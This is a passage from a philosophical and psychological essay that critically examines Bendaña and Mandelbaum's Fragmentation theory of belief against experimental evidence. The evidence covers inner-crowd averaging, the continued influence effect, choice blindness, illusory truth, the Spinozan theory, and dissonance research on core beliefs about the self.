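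In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with psychology students in Belgium after registering their plans. The table gives the mean squared error in both studies, where lower is better. A guess that is off by 20 percentage points has a squared error of 400.

| Study and delay | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of both | Gain over first guess |
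|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 47 |
| Vul and Pashler, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 95 |
| Steegen and colleagues, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 48 |
| Steegen and colleagues, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 50 |

Averaging helped in all four groups. In the original study, it helped about twice as much after three weeks, but in the replication the delay made almost no difference to the gain over the first guess. Steegen and colleagues did find a larger gain over the second guess after the delay, but because the original data showed no significant difference on that measure, they describe the evidence about delay as mixed.

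Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the Web wrongly predicts that a second guess made without learning anything new will only add error, because people would have used everything they know for their first guess. If Fragmentation is right, a person asked again later may consult a different fragment, which contains different information and so leads to different mistakes. A delay makes this more likely and weakens the influence of the first guess.

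Adding a worse guess can still improve an average, however. Suppose that neither guess is systematically too high or too low. Let s₁ and s₂ be the typical sizes of their errors (strictly, the standard deviations) and r the correlation between the errors. The mean squared error of the average is

(s₁² + s₂² + 2r·s₁·s₂)/4.

If s₁ = 10, s₂ = 12 and r = 0.5, the average has a mean squared error of (100 + 144 + 120)/4 = 91. The first guess alone has a mean squared error of 100, so the average is better even though the second guess is worse and shares some of the first one's mistakes. With these values of s₁ and s₂, averaging helps as long as r is below 0.65. If r were 0.8, the average's mean squared error would be 109, and people would do better to keep their first guess.

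Explaining why the errors are partly independent doesn't require separate stores. Vul and Pashler's experiment is usually taken to suggest that a person's knowledge is a probability distribution and that each guess is a sample from it. Suppose someone's knowledge about airports makes numbers around 24 seem most plausible, their guesses vary around 24 with a standard deviation of 10, and the correct answer is 30. A single guess has a mean squared error of 6² + 10² = 136. Averaging two independent guesses reduces this to 6² + 10²/2 = 86, even though the person consulted the same store both times and used everything in it.

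Sampling alone doesn't explain why a delay should help, because two independent samples are equally independent whether they are taken a minute or three weeks apart. A sampling theorist must also assume that people remember their first guess and stay close to it, or that ideas that have just come to mind are likely to do so again. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also appeal to the influence of the first guess, so both sides can use that explanation. But their account makes it surprising that averaging helps at all when people answer twice in one sitting. The students in Steegen and colleagues' immediate group stayed at the same computers in the same room, yet they gained almost as much from averaging as those who waited three weeks.

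Other replications have mostly found that averaging helps. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, conclude from this research that the average is usually at least slightly better than the first guess. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* reports a benefit from combining several decisions by the same person in a different task, matching photographs of unfamiliar faces. Averaging can fail when the correct answer is near the end of the scale. In an experiment described in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*, people guessed what percentage of American adults own a mobile phone (the answer was 95), then guessed again from the point of view of someone who disagreed with them. Their second guesses were often extreme, which made the average worse.

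The best evidence that delay matters comes from competitions at a Dutch casino chain, where people guessed the number of objects in a giant plastic champagne glass for a prize of €100,000. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed about 1.2 million of these guesses. Averaging a person's two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% when they were submitted at once, and by about 30% when they were submitted more than five weeks apart. The correlation between the guesses fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5 as the delay grew. For two equally good guesses, the formula above gives reductions of 10% and 25% at those correlations, so the falling correlation could account for most of the difference.

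The players chose when to guess again, and could look at the glass again or ask their friends before they did. Some of the benefit of waiting may therefore have come from new information, a possibility Bendaña and Mandelbaum have to rule out for their argument to work. Van Dolder and van den Assem also separated each person's errors into a fixed personal bias and random variation between guesses. After they removed the effects of learning, the bias varied about twice as much between people as the guesses varied within a person. Averaging any number of one person's guesses was therefore no more accurate than averaging the guesses of about one and a half people. If players consulted different fragments in different weeks, those fragments must have shared most of their errors. A more direct test would keep the delay the same and have some people make their second guess in the original room and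 others in a new one. If the room determines which fragment people consult, the first and second guesses of those who moved should be less closely correlated than the guesses of those who stayed.

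## Do people store beliefs that contradict each other?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that people store outright contradictions, believing both P and not-P. Making two different guesses about airports isn't an example, because neither guess was a settled belief. Stored contradictions would be awkward for the Web, on which all of a person's beliefs guide them at once. Somebody who believed both that a bridge was closed and that it was open would have to plan a route around it and a route across it at the same time.

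Contradictions alone don't establish Fragmentation, however. Someone with a single store of beliefs who brings only part of it to mind at a time could also use P on one occasion and not-P on another. Bendaña and Mandelbaum accept that contradictions count in their favour to the extent that context determines which belief a person uses.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum give the example of the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that a street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Lewis could discover the inconsistency only by thinking about all three at once, so a defender of the Web can treat it as a slip. Bendaña and Mandelbaum therefore rely mostly on experiments in which people seem to believe both a claim and its denial.

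There are at least two other ways to interpret such experiments. A person may have had no opinion until the experimenter asked, and then made one up to suit the question. Or the answer may reflect a passing impression, such as a feeling that a sentence sounds familiar, while the person's only stored belief on the subject is different.

### The warehouse fire

The most important experiment is one that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994. People read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. As Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe it, the fifth message said that the room where the fire started contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Some people read in the next message that there had been no such cans or cylinders, while others read this correction at the end. After ten minutes on another task, they all answered questions such as why the fire had spread so quickly and what might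 have caused the toxic fumes. Typical answers were "burning paint" and "the pressurized cylinders". Psychologists call this reliance on corrected information the continued influence effect.

According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 90% of the people who saw the correction still referred to the paint or gas, and an average of 4.9 of their ten inferences fit the retracted story. But when asked, everyone who read the correction late remembered it, as did over 90% of those who read it immediately.

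The figure of 4.9 is hard to interpret without knowing how people answer if they never read about the paint. Johnson and Seifert (1993) provide this comparison in an earlier conference paper, *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*. They gave versions of the same story to 61 students in one experiment and 81 in another, always putting the correction near the end.

| Experiment | What people read about the paint and gas | Average number of answers that fitted them |
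|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the warehouse closet, no correction | 3.88 |
| 1 | In the closet, later corrected | 3.40 |
| 1 | In a shop across the street | 1.13 |
| 2 | In the closet, no correction | 4.32 |
| 2 | In the closet, later corrected | 4.14 |
| 2 | In the closet, later corrected, with evidence of arson | 2.60 |
| 2 | Not mentioned, with evidence of arson | 2.10 |

Without evidence of arson, the correction made almost no difference. But the scoring was generous. It counted any answer that blamed carelessness or mentioned the closet without saying it was empty, so even people who had read nothing about paint in the warehouse gave more than one such answer on average. In the first experiment, only about 2.3 of the 3.4 answers therefore seem to be due to the retracted message, and the figure of 4.9 probably includes some answers that people would have given anyway. Memory for the correction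 was also a little worse than in the figures Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite. In the first experiment, 80% of those who had read the correction recalled it. In the second, 95% of those who had read only the correction recalled it, compared with 75% of those who had also read about arson.

Most of the people who read about the shop across the street (80%) remembered what it sold but hardly used it to explain the fire, so the effect doesn't come just from having paint in mind. People used the paint as an explanation when it had seemed to be part of the cause, and used it much less if they had another cause to replace it. But people given evidence of arson still mentioned the paint or gas directly 3.25 times on average, compared with 0.29 times for people who had never read about them.

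Later research has confirmed the effect, although corrections usually work better than this one did. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, a correction typically makes people rely less on the error, but often still more than people who never saw it. The effect occurs even when people remember the correction well, and *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that warning people about the effect in advance only reduces it. The evidence is mixed when the retracted claim is about someone's character. *Did he or didn't he* suggests that, to keep influencing people, such a claim may need to fit with what else they know about the person, as the paint fitted with the fumes.

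### Two fragments, or one correction badly used?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people store the error in one fragment, about the causes of the fire, and the correction in another. A question about causes opens the fragment with the error, and a question about corrections opens the other. They think people might separate the two because the correction didn't offer another cause, or because time had passed.

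Neither reason fits easily with their account of how fragments form. Johnson and Seifert's students read a single booklet about a single fire, without going anywhere new. If reading a few sentences takes long enough to open a new fragment, the students should have needed several fragments for one short story. Bendaña and Mandelbaum also say that a correction should go into a new fragment if the reader is under cognitive load, meaning that something else is taking up their attention. But in their café example, cognitive load has the opposite effect, keeping information about warblers in the fragment for the place where you learned it.

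A fragment about causes should also open when somebody asks what caused the fire. Yet when Johnson and Seifert asked their 61 students directly what was responsible, only eight (13%) blamed the paint and gas. The others blamed such things as faulty wiring and arson, or didn't answer. Since the eight are the total for all three groups, presumably most of the students who never read a correction also blamed something else. People seem to have used the paint mainly to explain details such as the fumes, which we wouldn't expect if they had stored it under the cause of the fire.

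Psychologists usually explain the effect without separate fragments. One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event as they read about it and fail to revise it completely. Removing the paint would leave the fumes unexplained, so they keep using the paint to explain them. Another is that both the error and the correction are in memory, but the error sometimes comes to mind alone. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* treats these explanations as complementary. *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change* adds that the correction is not supposed to come to mind alone, because people who retrieve it automatically retrieve the error too. This seems natural, since it is hard to remember that there were no gas cylinders without thinking of gas cylinders, but it is less natural if the error is in a fragment that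 stays closed.

Larue has simulated the effect as a product of ordinary memory processes, using ideas from ACT-R, a computer architecture in which facts compete for retrieval from one declarative memory. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 2011 model by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues as "an instance of Fragmentation". In that model, people sample from a memory that may contain duplicates and contradictions. But the model supports at most three of Bendaña and Mandelbaum's five theses. They don't claim that it divides memory into separately accessible structures, or that it makes the beliefs with the most copies the hardest to revise.

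Some people may also remember the correction without believing it. According to *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, people's willingness to accept a retraction affects how much the error influences them. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes a tendency to believe errors more than corrections, whoever issues them. Someone who thinks "the police say there were no cylinders, but I expect there were" doesn't hold contradictory beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reply in effect that people also drew inferences from the correction, and they assume that anyone who relies on a claim in a non-hypothetical inference believes it. But a question about the "possible" cause of the fumes invites people to speculate, so those who answer "burning paint" may not be expressing a belief about what happened.

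An experiment designed for another purpose comes close to testing whether storing beliefs separately matters. Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, had students read an error and its correction either in the same room or in two different rooms. Everyone then answered questions in a third room that measured, from 0 to 10, how much they relied on the error. If new rooms open new fragments, students who stayed in one room would have stored the contradiction in a single fragment and should have resolved it. Students who changed rooms could have stored the error and the correction in separate fragments, so they should have relied on the error more.

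People who changed location did not score higher in either experiment. In the first, 55 people who stayed in one room scored 4.0 on average and 55 who moved scored 3.6, which is good evidence against the predicted increase. People in a separate online sample who read no correction scored 6.5. In the second experiment, 100 people played a detective in virtual reality. They read clues in the living room of a burgled house, some of which made the owner's son look guilty, and later read emails clearing him. Those who read the emails in the living room scored 4.2, and those who read them in a police station scored 3.4. This difference is the opposite of what was predicted, but the evidence that it is real is weak.

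Bendaña and Mandelbaum could point out that the police-station fragment was active most recently, so people were more likely to use the correction stored there. This might explain the lower score but not the higher one, because people who read everything in the living room should have had no contradiction left. A better reply is that the corrections weren't exact denials. The emails said that the son had been out of town, whereas the clues said that he had gambling debts. Both can be true, so perhaps nothing in the living-room fragment triggered a revision. Sanderson and colleagues took their results as evidence that people fail to retrieve the correction, not that they fail to combine it with the error.

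A more recent experiment favours the other explanation. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026), Hey, Schaper and Bayen had 435 people read that a town had shut its waterworks because a company had dumped chemicals in the water, and then that there was no evidence against the company. The accusation and the retraction each came from either a respected journalist or an unreliable blogger. Some people learned the source just before reading each statement, and others just afterwards. The researchers asked people what they thought had happened after each statement.

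The sources affected people's final judgements only if people knew the sources before reading. This is hard to explain if the effect arises entirely when people retrieve the statements, because everyone had known the sources for some time before the final questions. It makes sense if people build an account of the event while they read and later rely on it. The two experiments therefore support different explanations of how corrections fail, but neither gives much reason to think that people stored the correction in a separate fragment.

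### Remembering the correction while using the error

People who remember the correction but still use the error are a problem for Merge, the process meant to make conflicting fragments consistent when both are active. Before the questionnaire, Johnson and Seifert asked their students to write down everything they remembered from the messages. Anyone who wrote down both the cylinders and the correction had both in mind within a few minutes of each other, and probably at the same time. Merge should then have removed one of them, but errors still appeared in the answers ten minutes later. Merge should also have been able to occur when people read the correction, since it was about the cans and cylinders they had just read about.

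Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier findings that a retraction works better if it repeats the claim it retracts, presumably because readers are more likely to notice the conflict. We would expect this if something like Merge exists. But the error usually keeps some of its influence, whereas Merge is supposed to leave a consistent fragment.

Merge removes the weaker of two conflicting beliefs, so Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say that it removed the belief that there were no cylinders, and that people only remember that somebody issued a correction. This is consistent with Merge, but it means that these people no longer have contradictory beliefs, and the experiment was supposed to show that they do. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could say instead that the mind sequestered the belief in the cylinders. But sequestering cuts a belief's inferential links, and the only reason to think that people still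 have this belief is that they use it in inferences. Their remaining option is to say that the two fragments were never quite active together, which requires very rapid switching and is difficult to test.

Hey and colleagues report a result that would be even harder to reconcile with Merge, if it holds up. Among people who knew the sources before reading, what they thought after the accusation predicted their final judgements about as well as what they thought after the retraction (standardised effects of 0.30 and 0.35). Hey and colleagues infer that these people kept their original account of the event alongside a revised one, and that both came to mind and influenced the final answers. The two conflicting accounts would then have been active together without either removing the other. But Hey and colleagues want the result replicated before drawing conclusions, because they hadn't predicted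 it and it didn't appear among people who learned about the sources afterwards.

### Opinions that depend on the question

In a 1992 experiment by Craig Anderson and Kathryn Kellam, people formed an opinion by thinking about how a liking for risk might be related to being a good firefighter. They then saw a graph that contradicted this opinion. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that people understood and accepted the data and used the data to answer abstract questions about firefighters in general, but went back to their original opinion when answering questions about concrete cases.

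When people answer abstract and concrete questions differently, this could be because they have one belief in a fragment that opens for general questions and another in a fragment that opens for particular ones. But the two answers might not conflict. Somebody can accept that cautious firefighters do better on average and still expect a particular daredevil to do well, perhaps because they can easily imagine him running into a burning house. The answers would show a contradiction only if both questions were about the same thing. Even then, people might be working out the concrete answer from an explanation they remember instead of retrieving a stored answer.

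Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that experimental philosophers have found many similar cases. For instance, someone might say that nobody in a fully determined universe could be to blame for anything, and then blame a particular murderer in that universe. Hardly anybody has a stored opinion about blame in determined universes before being asked. It seems more likely that people construct both answers on the spot, and that a vivid murder affects how they do so. If they remember both answers, they may end up with contradictory beliefs, but only because they were asked.

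Choice blindness raises a similar difficulty. In the best-known version, an experimenter shows people two faces, asks which is more attractive, briefly hides the faces, and then presents the one they rejected as the one they chose. Most people don't notice and explain why they preferred it. In 2012, Lars Hall and colleagues did something similar with moral and political opinions in Sweden. Some people had agreed that an action that might harm the innocent can still be morally permissible. When the experimenters changed "permissible" to "forbidden", some of these people failed to notice and defended the new statement.

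Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that half the Swedish population had no settled attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest instead that these people held both attitudes, and different stimuli brought out one or the other. They think this explains how people can usually answer surveys consistently yet defend the opposite view in an experiment.

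But nothing in the experiment shows that people held the second attitude before the experimenters altered the form. They saw what looked like their own answer, had no reason to suspect a trick, and came up with reasons for it. Anyone who can think of arguments on both sides of a question could do that without believing both. The faces make this especially clear. People had only just seen them, and it would be strange if they had already stored the belief that each was more attractive than the other. (The moral example isn't a strict contradiction either, since some actions that might harm the innocent could be permissible and others forbidden.)

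Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that the effects last and influence later decisions. This suggests that defending a view can lead people to adopt it, so they may really hold the second attitude by the end of the experiment. If the first attitude also survives, people should sometimes return to it when asked the original question in a different setting. If they have simply changed their minds, they have a single belief whose content changed during the experiment.

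### Falsehoods that sound familiar

People are more likely to think a statement is true if they have come across it before. In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that this illusory truth effect occurs even when people know the answer. For example, reading "A sari is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots" made people more inclined to believe it, even if they could name the skirt correctly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum report that, after a single repetition, people judged about half of such known falsehoods to be true when they had to choose between "true" and "false". It is hard to say how much of this was due to repetition without the corresponding figure for falsehoods they hadn't seen before.

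Bendaña and Mandelbaum interpret these people as believing both that the skirt is a kilt and that it is a sari. In a more recent defence of the same idea, Porot and Mandelbaum say that the simplest explanation of the illusory truth effect is that mere exposure to information causes belief. They cite work in which repetition raised truth ratings even for the statement "The Earth is a perfect square".

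But a higher truth rating doesn't necessarily show belief. Someone can move from "certainly false" to "almost certainly false" without coming to believe that the Earth is square. Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention that people also give higher truth ratings to sentences in an easy-to-read font. The font makes a sentence easier to process without adding information, and people seem to take this ease as a sign of truth. Repetition also makes a sentence easier to process, so it could raise the rating in the same way. The person would then have one stored belief, that the skirt is a kilt, and a passing impression that the sentence about saris sounds right.

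This is still a problem for the Web. If everything a person knew guided every judgement, the belief about kilts would have settled the matter immediately. It didn't, so people sometimes make judgements without using relevant things they know. Fragmentation can explain this, but so can the view that people have one store and don't always search it before answering.

### Does understanding a claim mean believing it?

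Bendaña and Mandelbaum have a more general reason to expect contradictions. They hold that understanding a claim automatically produces a belief in it, a view they call the Spinozan theory, after the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. The person can then reject the claim, but this takes time, attention and motivation, and people are often short of all three. On the rival Cartesian theory, a person can understand a claim without taking a position on it, and accepting it takes as much effort as rejecting it. On the Spinozan theory, everybody ends up with contradictory beliefs because everybody comes across claims that contradict each other.

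The main evidence comes from experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues. In 1990, they had people read statements and learn whether each was true or false. People who were distracted later misremembered false statements as true far more often than true statements as false. In 1993, people read a police report containing details labelled as false and then recommended a prison sentence. Under cognitive load, they recommended longer sentences when the false details made the crime seem worse and shorter ones when the details excused it. Porot and Mandelbaum conclude that people were using these details as premises, as they would any other belief, rather than merely taking them in.

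There is a less dramatic explanation of the first result. Suppose people remember a statement's label with probability m, and otherwise guess "true" with probability g. They will mistake a false statement for a true one with probability

(1 − m)g,

and a true statement for a false one with probability (1 − m)(1 − g). If m = 0.6 and g = 0.7, the probabilities are 28% and 12%. If cognitive load reduces m to 0.4, they rise to 42% and 18%. People would then mistake falsehoods for truths much more often than the reverse, merely because they assume that most of what they read is true. They wouldn't need to have believed any of the false statements when they first read them.

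This explanation implies that cognitive load should also make people somewhat worse at recognising true statements. Gilbert and colleagues reported that it didn't, which favours the Spinozan theory unless people who forget a label guess "true" nearly every time. The prison sentences are less decisive, because readers who had lost track of which details were false would naturally have treated those details as part of the case, no matter when they came to believe them.

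Bendaña and Mandelbaum give an example that doesn't depend on people forgetting that information was labeled false. In a 1985 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, people learned that information was false before they received it, and it still affected their inferences. But as with the warehouse fire, this influence doesn't by itself show that they believed the information.

Hugo Mercier and other defenders of "epistemic vigilance" think that people are much less gullible than the Spinozan theory implies. They argue that communication could never have evolved unless listeners were good at detecting lies and incompetence, and that propaganda, advertising and fake news persuade fewer people than we tend to suppose. Porot and Mandelbaum reply that people can check claims, but that checking takes effort and people do it mainly when they expect somebody to attack their beliefs. A religious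 believer at dinner with two famous atheists will examine every remark, but may accept a stranger's remark about chipmunks without thinking. On this view, examples of successful vigilance don't refute the Spinozan theory, because it already allows that people can reject claims.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because Porot and Mandelbaum can attribute belief to automatic acceptance and disbelief to a separate process of rejection. They also allow that people in a sceptical frame of mind can reject information quickly. If people can do this often, they may discard most false claims before storing them for long, which would weaken the argument that everyone must hold many contradictory beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum call the theory controversial but consider it the best explanation available.

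The Spinozan theory also doesn't explain why contradictions would last. If a person automatically believed both a claim and its denial while the same fragment was active, that fragment would contain an explicit contradiction, which the mind should notice and remove. Both beliefs would survive only if they were stored in different fragments, and the theory gives no reason why they would be.

### Contradictions without the Spinozan theory

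Bendaña and Mandelbaum's case is somewhat less general without the Spinozan theory, but they don't need the theory to explain how people acquire contradictory beliefs. People can acquire them simply because they usually trust what others tell them and don't compare it with everything they already think. The woman who heard one thing about her report at the office and another at home could have believed both after ordinary reflection. The continued influence effect doesn't depend on the theory either, since why people initially believe a news report about a fire needs no special explanation.

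A survey about vision suggests that contradictions may also be common in everyday thinking. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2023), in *Fragmented and conflicted*, asked people without philosophical training how far they agreed with statements and pictures representing two views. According to Direct Realism, when you look at a tomato you are directly aware of the tomato. According to Indirect Realism, you are directly aware of something in your mind, such as an image, and aware of the tomato only through it. Many people agreed with both views, and few consistently favoured Direct Realism, which philosophers often assume is the common-sense view.

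Fischer and colleagues describe their results as consistent with recent accounts of belief fragmentation. The conflict is more likely to come from ideas that people already had, because the survey, unlike the warehouse experiment, didn't introduce an error and then correct it. People may have picked up one view from looking at things and the other from diagrams of the eye at school. But few have asked whether the two are compatible, and it takes some philosophy to see that they aren't. Neither view is the other with a "not" added, so by Bendaña and Mandelbaum's definition even the Web could contain both. People also endorsed both views in the same survey, where the surroundings stayed the same. If each view were in its own fragment, something about the individual statements or pictures must have determined which fragment opened.

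## Why are beliefs about oneself so hard to change?

When two of a person's beliefs conflict, one usually has to give way, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that a few beliefs about oneself hardly ever do. They call these core beliefs, and their examples include the beliefs that one is a good person, a smart person, and a reliable and consistent person. People may be unaware of their core beliefs and may also hold the opposite beliefs. Some people lack these core beliefs and really do think they are bad.

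According to Multiple Resistance, this stubbornness comes from copies, so core beliefs should have copies in a great many fragments, perhaps in all of them. These copies would also connect core beliefs to many other beliefs, so people could use core beliefs in reasoning about almost anything. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that the strength of a core belief depends only "in part" on the number of copies, so other causes may contribute too.

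The Web predicts that beliefs about logic and arithmetic should be the hardest to change. Bendaña and Mandelbaum challenge this by asking readers to compare two pieces of news. One is that mathematicians have invented algebras in which 2 + 2 doesn't necessarily equal 4. The other is that leading ethicists have been watching you closely and have concluded that you are a very bad person. You would probably be curious about the first and take the experts' word for it, but the second would upset you, and you would be unlikely to accept it on any evidence.

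The comparison isn't quite fair. On a clock with only three hours, two hours after two o'clock is one o'clock, so in a sense 2 + 2 = 1. You can accept this and still believe that two apples and two apples make four. A closer parallel to the ethicists would be a mathematician who insisted that they make five, and few people would believe that. Being upset by news is also different from rejecting it, since someone can be devastated by a medical diagnosis and still fully believe it.

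### An argument for liking the Marines

The main evidence for core beliefs comes from effort justification, the tendency to like something more after suffering or working hard for it. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills give the example of people who travel a long way to see a film. We would expect the film to impress them more than people who see it at their local cinema.

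1cademy's *Aronson and Mills' Experiment on Justification of Effort* describes a test of this idea in which college students volunteered for a campus group that discussed the psychology of sex. Some had a difficult initiation, some an easy one, and some none. They then took part in a deliberately boring discussion. Those who had the difficult initiation liked the group significantly more than the others did.

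Gerard and Mathewson modified the experiment to rule out other explanations in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). As Bendaña and Mandelbaum report, people who had to endure stronger electric shocks to join a group liked it more, but only if the shocks were a condition of joining. If people had simply associated the group with pain, stronger shocks should have made them like it less. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people were reasoning, unconsciously, about why they had put up with the shocks. A woman who has survived a long and painful initiation into the Marines might reason like this:

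1. I went through a great deal to join the Marines.
2. Only an idiot would do that for something they didn't like.
3. I'm not an idiot.
4. So I must like the Marines.

This is meant to solve an old problem for dissonance theory. A smoker who thinks smoking is bad for them may feel uncomfortable, but "I smoke" and "smoking is bad" don't contradict each other. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think a core belief supplies the missing contradiction. If the recruit disliked the Marines, she could infer from the first two steps that she was an idiot, which contradicts the third. She avoids the contradiction by deciding that she likes them. Since the same reasoning could apply to buying a fridge or choosing a restaurant, Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that core beliefs must be available whatever people are thinking about.

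The recruit can hardly deny the first step, because she remembers the initiation. The second looks much easier to reject. Aronson and Mills's students went through the initiation before they found out how dull the discussion was, and it isn't idiotic to be disappointed by something you couldn't try first. Bendaña and Mandelbaum need to explain why people would unconsciously accept such a poor premise. Even if people do accept it, the experiment shows only that they would rather change a mild opinion about a group than think themselves stupid. It doesn't compare the strength of core beliefs with the strength of beliefs about arithmetic.

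Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that the effect disappears in people with low self-esteem, whether an experimenter has lowered it or it comes with depression. This makes sense if these people lack the third premise. But the three papers they cite have titles about aggression, dishonest behaviour and self-presentation, not initiations, so they may support a general link between self-esteem and dissonance better than this specific claim. In any case, removing a premise would block the argument, however many copies of that premise other people have.

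### How well do the experiments replicate?

The largest recent test of dissonance theory used induced compliance, in which people write an essay against their own position. According to the theory, their opinions should move further towards the essay's position if they freely agreed to write it, because people who had to write it have an excuse. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would presumably say that people who freely agreed infer that only a dishonest person would choose to argue for something they didn't believe.

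Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, based their test on a 1983 experiment that had only 30 participants and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations, far larger than is typical in social psychology. The replication recruited 4,898 people across 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and its planners wanted to be able to detect a difference as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Some students wrote an essay in favour of a policy they opposed, such as higher tuition fees, after an experimenter reminded them that doing so was entirely up to them. Others were simply told to write the same essay, and a third group wrote about a neutral topic.

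The reminder made students feel freer to refuse. Among those who argued against their own views, students who received it rated their freedom to refuse at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 for those who didn't. But it made no significant difference to their opinions afterwards. Students who had argued against their own views did end up with different opinions from those who had written about a neutral topic. A simple explanation, which doesn't require any threat to their opinion of themselves, is that someone who has just thought of several arguments for higher fees may find higher fees a little more reasonable.

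This result also affects other evidence about dissonance. Porot and Mandelbaum describe a 1974 experiment in which students took a pill of powdered milk before writing an essay against allowing controversial speakers on campus. Students who wrote the essay voluntarily tended to change their minds, unless they had been told that the pill would make them tense. Presumably these students blamed the pill for their discomfort and so had no need to change their minds. But the experiment depends on the effect of free choice that the 39 laboratories failed to find, and Vaidis and colleagues list it among the studies with only about 20 people in each group.

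Vaidis and colleagues didn't test initiations, so effort justification could still be real. In *What Does Being Initiated Severely Into a Group do?*, Kamau repeated Aronson and Mills's experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward after the initiation. The effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people received the reward. This gives some support to the idea that people look for a justification, but each of the four groups had fewer than 20 people. A third method, the free-choice paradigm, tests whether people come to prefer an option because they chose it. Researchers have raised many concerns about this method's validity, according to *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance in the Induced Compliance*, a plan for reanalysing the multilab data. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that the same style of reasoning appears in all the traditional dissonance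 experiments, so they can't treat the failure of one kind of experiment as irrelevant to the rest.

### Would more copies make a belief harder to change?

Even if core beliefs resist revision more than any others, it doesn't follow that they have the most copies. People use arithmetic almost everywhere, for instance to check the bill at a bar, count coins for a locker at the pool or work out how long they have until a meeting. If using a belief in a new place tends to create a copy there, "2 + 2 = 4" should have about as many copies as "I am a good person". Multiple Resistance would then make much the same prediction about arithmetic as the Web does.

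Bendaña and Mandelbaum could reply that people don't need copies of arithmetic because it is part of the mind's architecture. Porot and Mandelbaum allow that this might be true of *modus ponens*. But someone with *modus ponens* built in would keep reasoning with it whatever logicians told them, so it would resist revision completely without any copies.

In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow that beliefs about the self may be built in too. This would undermine Multiple Resistance, because the beliefs it was supposed to explain would get their strength from something other than copies. It would also be hard to explain why, as Mandelbaum and Porot say, people with clinical depression tend not to believe that they are good, smart and rational.

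A more basic difficulty is that extra copies of a belief don't protect the copy under attack, even if they can bring the belief back later. If the ethicists give you their verdict in Bar Bert, fifty copies of "I am a good person" in other fragments could explain why you feel fine about yourself again at the office on Monday, but not why you reject the verdict on the spot, which is the reaction Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe.

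By January, you have relied on the same belief about what year it is for twelve months, at work, at the bank and at home. You readily accept that the year has changed, but you still write the old one on forms for a week. Habit may be enough to explain this, but we should also expect it if a belief has many copies and people don't mind losing it.

Copies might still be useful for another reason. A core belief can affect your opinion of the Marines only if it is active when you think about them, and a copy in every fragment would guarantee that. But a single copy that was always active would guarantee it too.

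### The psychological immune system

Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, had already explained resistance by proposing that people have a psychological immune system, which adjusts their beliefs to ward off serious threats to their sense of self. This explanation doesn't mention copies. On this account, the more someone identifies with a belief, the more likely an attack on it is to trigger the system. If the belief doesn't matter much to them, they may keep it because that is easier than changing it, but they have no reason to hold it more firmly than before.

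Mandelbaum was arguing against the view that people update their beliefs by something close to Bayes' rule:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

P(H) is how probable someone thinks a hypothesis H is before seeing the evidence E, and P(H|E) is how probable they should think it afterwards. Suppose a woman is 80% sure of H, and then accepts evidence that had a 10% chance of turning up if H is true and a 50% chance if H is false. Her new probability should be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10), or about 44%. Whatever the exact numbers, she should become less confident in H if she accepts evidence that is less likely if H is true than if H is false.

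In a 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, people read an article, supposedly suppressed by the *New York Times*, about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that Jesus was not the Son of God. Christians who thought the article was false kept their faith at the same strength. Those who thought it was true said they believed in Jesus's divinity more strongly than before. Mandelbaum considers a Bayesian reply, that a firm believer might take such an article as a sign of an attempt to deceive them. But a believer who did that would be rejecting the evidence, and the people whose faith grew had accepted it.

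Porot and Mandelbaum later distinguished explicitly between two ways people respond to evidence. If you believe that the Amazon is the world's longest river and see evidence that the Nile is longer, an ordinary process weighs the evidence and you easily change your mind. When evidence threatens a core belief, the psychological immune system takes over. Which process responds depends on the content of the belief and how much the person cares about it. Someone who decided this morning that they had been brilliant in an interview could therefore resist bad news about it this afternoon, even if they had only one copy of the belief.

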